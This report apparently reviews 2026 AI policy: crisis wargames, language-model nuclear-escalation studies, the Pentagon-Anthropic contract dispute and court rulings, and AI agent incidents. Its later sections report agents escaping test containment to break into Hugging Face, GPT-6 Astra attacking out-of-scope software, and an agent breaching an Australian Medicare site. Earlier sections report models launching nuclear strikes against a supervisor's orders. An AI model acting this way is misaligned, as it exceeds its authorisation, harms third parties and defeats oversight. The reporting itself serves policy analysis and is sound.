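The groups differed in which problems they noticed. Two discussed how the public would react, and players in both disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the communications networks, although all four recommended responses that required coordinating with companies and foreign governments. Running a scenario more than once is useful because one group may notice a flaw that the others missed.

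Of the 50 people on the participant list, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, so the players weren't a cross-section of the government. All eleven people in the fourth group had worked in government, but only one of the twelve in the third had. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. If the third and fourth groups gave different advice, it would be hard to tell whether the players' experience or the changed scenario was the cause.

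### A pandemic, and three European cabinets

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) had a larger sample of 119 people in ten runs. In its scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create. The virus causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players debated whether AI had transformed biological weapons or only made existing threats worse, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. They could agree on this without settling either debate because it would also help against a natural virus.

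*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, run with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. Acting against the company would mean admitting the government's own failure and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards appeared that anyone could download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

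The European officials spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also had no independent way to evaluate the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. The Americans surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had described much the same weaknesses in their own government.

Three weeks after the European report came out, OpenAI revealed that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, so in this real case, too, the developer disclosed its models' role. *Red Kraken*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recounts the incident.

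### Language models compared with human experts

Before using a language model in place of an official, researchers need to check that it makes similar choices. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to 48 teams, made up of 214 people from government, the military, intelligence and academia, and to three OpenAI models. These were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. In each simulated game, a single model wrote the discussion among all six members of a team and then gave the team's decision.

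The teams advise the president during a standoff between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. First they recommend how to respond and when to use a new AI-enabled weapon. Then they learn that the president used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that it malfunctioned and caused casualties among the militia. They have to plan a response to China's reaction.

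GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less by this measure. These counts include every action for which the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with only 48 human teams they could easily have missed a small one.

Payne, whose own study of language models came later, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the humans, but the detailed results are more mixed. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon handle targeting. Human teams that began by de-escalating became aggressive in the second move about 65 percent of the time, plus or minus roughly 15 points, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4 and about 85 percent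 for the other two models.

The simulated discussions were much less convincing than the choices. The players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the models to make them disagree more. The researchers called this a "farcical harmony", and the discussions contained almost none of the bargaining that Graham Allison described. Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, didn't significantly change the decisions. Both findings matter for anyone who hopes to use such models to predict what a government will do.

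### Newer models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

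In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for use against military forces in the disputed area. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of a simulated accident. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list of options, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

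| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The wins exclude games that a model played against itself. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its opponents learned to ignore its threats. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have badly misjudged it. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

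The models predicted each other's moves fairly well in the open-ended games, but sometimes made disastrous errors when there was a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on an earlier nuclear threat, so Claude interpreted this as weakening resolve and predicted at most a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Robert Jervis described human leaders making the same kind of mistake.

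Some of the aggression probably came from the instructions. Payne's scenario told certain leaders that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude quoted the phrase when explaining why it was threatening nuclear war. Payne describes the scenarios as "deliberately artificial" and says that researchers need to calibrate such simulations against human reasoning. He had no human players for comparison, so his 95 percent rate of nuclear use is no basis for estimating how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons, with or without AI advisers.

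Studies other than Payne's have also found that models escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes two of them, a 2024 study of five models and a 2025 study of twelve. In the 2025 study, models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's commands. Newer work includes *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which also covers proliferation and arms control.

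### When an AI agent played Beijing

On July 21, 2026, CSIS combined the two kinds of exercise. A bipartisan group from two U.S. House committees played Washington, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. Its makers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The game was set during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. Each side distributed tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI software that plans shipments, and won a target by having three more tokens on it than the other side.

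Red Kraken first attacked the West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. The Americans then protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed, so the agent added attacks on logistics software. In the third move, it targeted cargo-scheduling data. CSIS concluded that the game showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing, and urged Congress to test draft laws against such agents.

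The game can't support that conclusion, because nobody compared the agent's moves with those of Chinese officers. The rules may explain the agent's success just as well, since it responded to defenses the Americans had already set up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 20 tokens and the Americans put two on every target. An attacker who can see this needs five tokens to win a target, and can win four. A player who knew nothing about China could do the same. The lawmakers did learn that they had left the logistics software open, which is useful to know whether or not Beijing would attack it.

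### Why an exercise isn't a forecast

Girven writes that the goal of RAND's exercises is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to manage mainly through rules made in advance, so policy will more likely develop in response to crises. Officials can at least rehearse those crises and find out what they lack. This is a reasonable defense, because an exercise can reveal a real gap even if the crisis it depicts never happens.

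The claim that policy will develop through crises is a forecast about government, and the evidence for it is mixed. President Biden's 2023 reporting rule came about without an AI disaster. Some people use exercises to help them predict, as Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors did for *AI 2027*.

A scenario's design can strongly affect what players recommend. Breaking Defense (2026) reported on an exercise that the US Army held in May with Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies. In the scenario, an enemy's AI adapted its attacks arguably faster than human defenders could respond. Afterwards Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, asked whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, since commanders might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. The question is fair, but players are bound to consider it when the scenario makes people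 too slow. In RAND's exercises, the organizers write the options that players start from.

The players also don't have to live with the consequences of their choices. Someone who recommends shutting down data centers in a two-hour game won't face legal action from the companies or lose an election over the damage to the economy. Officials in a real crisis might therefore be more cautious, but they might also be more drastic, because no game reproduces the fear of a real attack.

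The exercises have also been run only a few times. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to China, but even if only half of all such groups would want one, all four groups in a sample would still want one one time in sixteen. This calculation assumes the groups were a random sample, which they weren't.

Organizers could learn more by changing one feature of a scenario at random. Lamparth and colleagues did this with their human teams, varying the AI weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's behavior. Only China's behavior detectably affected the teams' choices. Smith and colleagues plan a similar variation, in which future players may be able to identify the attacker quickly. Organizers could also ask each player privately, before and after the game, how likely the real government is to take a particular step by a particular date. This would add a few minutes to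 a two-hour exercise and produce forecasts that could be scored later.

### The channel to Beijing

In September 2026, eleven months after RAND published its report on Robot Insurgency, the United States announced one of the things the players had requested, a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

This is the clearest case of one of these exercises anticipating a government action, but it isn't a successful forecast, because the players said a back channel would be helpful without predicting that the two governments would create one. RAND also listed it among seven capabilities and five playbooks, so it would be surprising if governments never acted on any of them. The idea wasn't new either, since Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. There is no evidence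 that the exercise influenced the decision.

To turn the players' advice into a forecast, someone would have had to estimate how likely the crisis was and what governments would do without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crisis like the one in Robot Insurgency has a 2 percent chance of happening within a year, and that the two governments would set up a channel with 90 percent probability if it happened and 10 percent if it didn't. The chance of a channel is then

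0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 ≈ 12 percent.

The exercise helps estimate only the 90 percent figure, and lowering that figure to 50 percent would reduce the forecast by less than one percentage point. Almost all of the forecast probability comes from the governments agreeing without such a crisis, as they did in 2026, and the players never discussed how likely that was.

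## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had to respond when Anthropic refused a term in its contract. The company would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The government threatened to force Anthropic to cooperate, then tried to cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors. In one of RAND's exercises, players instead had to respond to an AI company that asked the government for help.

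### From a contract to an ultimatum

The fullest account of the negotiations is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military users do things that ordinary customers could not, including offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

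These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once it was running on Pentagon systems. If an officer had broken the rules, the company might never have found out.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. This presumably left Michael little room to compromise.

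Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the department exclude it from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits. As Lin pointed out, Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

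Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation.

| Date | Measure | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth threatens to use the Defense Production Act | Never carried out |
| February 27 | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Ruled unlawful in California |
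| February 27 | Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with Anthropic | Ruled unlawful in California |
| March 3 | Hegseth excludes Anthropic from national security systems under a procurement law of 2010 | Ruled unlawful in California |
| March 3 | Hegseth excludes Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain under a law of 2018 | In force; upheld in Washington |

### What each side expected

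Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, so he seems to have thought Anthropic would lose a customer if negotiations failed. In an email on January 15, he wrote that the company's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave, and that it wasn't second-guessing the military's expertise. After February 24 he knew about the threats and still refused, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The company later told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the contract. A forecaster who assumed Anthropic would protect its revenue would have expected it to give in.

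Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors, and Trump wrote that the government didn't need Claude. On March 2, Michael signed a memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. But he apparently still expected a deal. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

Lin thought officials were punishing the company in public while negotiating with it in private. This would fit Graham Allison's view that a government's actions come from several players who want different things. But the officials may all have had the same plan and used the designation to get better terms. Other officials soon wanted Anthropic's help too. In April the White House discussed the company's new model, Mythos, with Amodei, and news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense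 Department, had begun to use the model.

The two sides were closer on actual uses of AI than their public statements suggest. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. They disagreed about who should decide whether to allow these uses if the department became interested in them later.

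### The case for "all lawful uses"

The government holds that elected officials, Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a company's terms of service shouldn't add rules no voter approved. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in April that military authority belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor supplying critical software while reserving control over its lawful military uses.

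The government also had practical worries. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. If exceptions did require a call, they would be of little use in an emergency, because officers would not have time to call when a swarm of drones was two minutes from a ship. The Pentagon also buys from several labs, and it would be hard to train officers on different rules for each model.

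### The case for limits

On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could be grave. A developer is well placed to know how reliable its model is, although the Pentagon also tests each model before using it. The argument would no longer hold if models became reliable enough.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, agencies can buy Americans' location records from commercial data brokers. No agency has enough staff to read all of them, but a model could turn them into a profile of every adult in a city. This might be lawful only because Congress never considered it. Anthropic's knowledge of its models helps it see what is possible, but doesn't give it any special authority on what the law should allow. The physicists who advised on the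 use of the atomic bomb in 1945 said much the same about themselves.

However, a company that declines to sell something is not making law. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a good answer to the government's complaint about control, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another company. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The answer would be weaker if every frontier developer insisted on the same limits, since the military could not then buy a frontier model without them.

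What counts as "lawful" can also change. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The department can change the directive without a vote in Congress, and was revising it in 2026. Parnell's assurance about autonomous weapons therefore depended mostly on the department's intentions. Hegseth's January strategy had promised to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism".

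Bills in Congress would write Anthropic's limits into law. If one passed, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude the prohibited uses, and the military could accept the limits without letting a vendor set them. Narrow majorities of practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology supported similar limits. But the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the institute filed a brief on Anthropic's side eight days before its survey began, so people who sided with the Pentagon may have been less willing to respond.

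### Why two courts disagreed

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against them on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. The law also did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

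Lin also thought the official reasons were a pretext. The Pentagon's rules require its intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it while he was negotiating the contract. He first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. When evidence showed that it couldn't, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and her ruling lets the Pentagon use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

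The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge it separately in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a war. The court upheld the designation on September 25, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

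Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may manipulate a product. Two of the three judges concluded that the law can apply to a supplier that isn't hostile, and that the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit military operations even if the company never changes a model after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law, too, required malice.

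The majority relied partly on two incidents that Lin had dismissed. In one, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the commercial model and that Anthropic fixed the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The appeals judges asked whether the Pentagon's worry was reasonable, a much easier standard for the government to meet.

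The judges also disagreed about the motive, although both courts had essentially the same record. Lin thought officials were punishing Anthropic's speech, while the majority in Washington thought they were reacting to its refusal of a contract term. A 2025 prediction that the government would punish an AI lab for criticizing it would therefore be right under Lin's findings but wrong under the majority's.

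On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former senior security officials supported the request, including Avril Haines, President Biden's Director of National Intelligence. They warned that no company could promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Employees of OpenAI and Google had already filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

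On November 18, the government asked the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court granted a rehearing in all three of those cases, so a fair estimate also needs the number of similar requests it refused. Federal appeals courts rehear well under 1 percent of their cases with all their judges, although a divided ruling on a new question makes a rehearing more likely than usual.

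The exclusion from Pentagon contracts remains in force until the court changes its ruling. Civilian agencies can still use Claude, and so can defense contractors in work unrelated to the Pentagon.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. The Act lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and demand information from companies, as Biden did with his 2023 reporting rule.

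| Order to an AI developer | Does the Act allow it? |
|---|---|
| Report large training runs and test results | Probably, though no court ruled on Biden's rule |
| Serve the military before other customers | Probably, if the company already sells the service |
| Provide an existing model without limits on its use | Disputed |
| Train a new model that refuses fewer requests | More doubtful |
| Give the state ownership, or replace the chief executive | No |

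The dispute over the third row depends on what Anthropic sells. The Commerce Department's rules for such orders normally let a company reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could say that its two limits were regular terms, since they had applied to the Pentagon from the start, and that it had never sold Claude without them. The government could answer that the product is the model, which is the same whatever the contract permits. It could also point out that the rules let the Commerce Department override a company's right to refuse, and that a law meant for emergencies would be of little use if suppliers could choose which emergencies to help with.

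The limits were purely contractual, so an order to drop them wouldn't have required technical work. Claude might still have refused some requests because of its training. Making Anthropic retrain it would mean ordering a new product, and the company could argue that forcing it to teach a model different values violates its freedom of speech. The government does have a precedent for ordering a new product, because the first Trump administration used the Defense Production Act during the Covid pandemic to have General Motors make ventilators, although General Motors had already begun working on them with a ventilator company.

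Congress let the Defense Production Act's original power to requisition property expire in 1953, so the government can't use the Act to nationalize companies. The plan in *AI 2027* to give one lab the other labs' data centers would have to rely on the Act's power to allocate facilities, and the owners would surely sue.

### The report about Nvidia's board

In November 2026, during a personal scandal, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. The board reinstated him on November 23. Later that week the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure the board, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*.

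The Act doesn't let a president make personnel changes at a private company, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* notes. But an administration official told the Post that the government could use the Act to make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, which would hurt profits. Such an order might well be legal, even though its real purpose would be to force a personnel change that the Act doesn't allow.

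The evidence is thin, since the several outlets that carried the story were repeating the Post, which relied on three unnamed people. An unnamed Pentagon official said the conversations "never happened", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. It's unclear whether anyone passed the idea on to Nvidia, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board didn't see the discussions as a threat. The evidence that Trump himself applied pressure is better, because he confirmed that he had called into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return.

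If the report is accurate, Pentagon leaders considered using the Act as leverage against two AI companies within a year and never invoked it against either. A threat can work even when its legal basis is doubtful, because the company may lose customers and investors long before a court rules.

### Whether anyone saw it coming

*AI 2027* named the law that Hegseth threatened to use, although in its story the White House plans to use it 18 months after the date of his actual threat. But in that story, as in Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of a merger of the labs, officials step in because AI is becoming extremely powerful and they want to secure it or control its development. Neither forecast describes a government punishing a lab for limiting how a customer may use a model the customer already has.

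Military contracting offered an obvious precedent. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies and didn't blacklist Google. Someone who relied on that case would have correctly predicted that the Pentagon would find another vendor, but not that it would punish Anthropic.

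The Trump administration's treatment of law firms was a better guide. In 2025 the president signed orders against several firms whose clients or lawyers he objected to. Some of the orders required agencies to find out which government contractors did business with the firms, and judges struck those orders down. A forecaster who compared Anthropic with those firms, rather than with other AI companies or weapons makers, could have expected the pressure on its customers and the government's loss in the first court.

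By the end of January, the clash itself was fairly predictable. Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, and Amodei had published an essay calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anyone who read both the order and the essay could have seen, without knowing how Claude works, that the company and the Pentagon were unlikely to agree.

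## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and what governments did

While the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over what the military could do with a model, AI developers lost control of some of their own tests. In mid-2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter. In one case, the developer didn't tell the government concerned until almost three months later, when it emailed a public inbox. Many people expect such incidents to lead to binding rules, and the 2026 incidents were the first serious test of that expectation.

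### What government testers may examine

The British and American governments can test frontier models before release only if the developers agree. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began this work in November 2023, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Within about a year it had reported results on four language models and run several pre-release tests, according to its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. According to its website, AISI tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024 jointly with its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

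The testers can find flaws the developer has missed. In July 2025, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws and at first thought they were useless to an attacker, but further work showed that an attacker who combined them with another method could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI chose this example for *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) to show that voluntary testing works, so it may not be typical.

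President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a framework for such reviews. On August 4 the White House went through a draft with the companies but had no plans to publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The article quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling this "baffling". Outsiders therefore can't check which models qualify for review or what the testers look for.

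The June order gave officials no new power to block a release, but the government could already stop one through export controls. That month it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under such controls, which in effect took them off the market, and worked with the company on their security before they became available again. Someone who had read only the order would have thought the government couldn't do this. The controls were the strictest American measure of the summer. They came a month before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so the capabilities of Anthropic's models seem to have been enough to prompt them.

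### A British forecast that failed

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on simulated cyberattacks. It found further progress on short hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. The simulated network, called The Last Ones, was small and weakly defended, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected organizations.

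AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

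The forecasters had built the test and studied almost every leading model, but they still underestimated how well the models would do. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys also underestimated AI progress. However, the test was easier than AISI had intended, because a configuration error gave the models a better starting position. It's hard to tell how much of the forecasters' underestimate this explains.

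The result is also limited because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and the network had automated protection but no human defenders, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. He expected models that anyone can download to have similar abilities during 2027, and advised organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

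AISI's other main finding was that GPT-6 Astra sometimes went beyond its instructions. In a simulation, the model completed an attack on software outside the limits of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its judgment. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

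OpenAI had written in its September safety report on GPT-6 Astra that the model was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. Both findings can be true, because most coding tasks offer few opportunities for a cyberattack and a more capable model will finish more of the attacks it starts. AISI had also turned off the filters that would normally block such attacks, and the model may have noticed that it was in a simulation. An official who had only OpenAI's figures would still have misjudged how Astra behaves in cyber tests.

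AISI tested Astra before its release in early September and published this finding on September 28. It could warn people about the model but had no legal power to delay its release.

Testing AI agents can itself be dangerous. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that on July 28, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. Most of those runs involved Mythos 5, and some involved GPT-5.6 Sol. A law that required only developers to report incidents would not cover an incident like this one, which began in a government laboratory.

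### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not find until July 20 that the agents were probably its own and had carried out the attack from July 11 to 13, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had escaped the environment meant to contain them during a test of their hacking ability.

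For six weeks, until independent accounts appeared, officials had to rely largely on the two companies involved to learn what had happened. On August 26 the evaluation group METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and the research group Redwood published its own report. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

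OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). If that's right, the danger lay in the company's internal testing. The Medicare incident, the British incident and the break-ins at three organizations that Anthropic disclosed in July also happened during development or testing. But governments had built their reviews around the release of a finished model. *AI 2027* had anticipated this gap in its account of uninformed British testers.

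Two American inquiries then became public. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. On September 30 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an industry-wide investigation to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). The FTC investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. Because it was confirmed only afterwards, someone who had predicted that an AI incident would lead to an FTC investigation would seem to have been right.

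### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to study medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), but the breach was the first known case of an AI agent entering Australian government systems without permission.

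On November 23 the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, so the record of who knew what is unusually good. The dates below are Australian and come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has broken in and nobody has noticed | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI knows, but Australia doesn't | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
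| Services Australia has the email, but the prime minister's office doesn't know | September 10 to 19 | 9 |
| The prime minister's office knows, but the public doesn't | September 19 to 24 | 5 |

OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12 but may have found it earlier, so the figure for the second delay is a minimum. OpenAI reported the break-in 83 days after it happened, counting both dates on the same country's calendar. Officials and journalists usually say 84 days, which counts from the American date of the break-in, June 18, to the Australian date of the email.

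OpenAI sent its email to an address for tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff saw it about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. That evening they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the site offline. They rated the impact "low". On September 18, a briefing for the minister stated that the incident had no regulatory implications.

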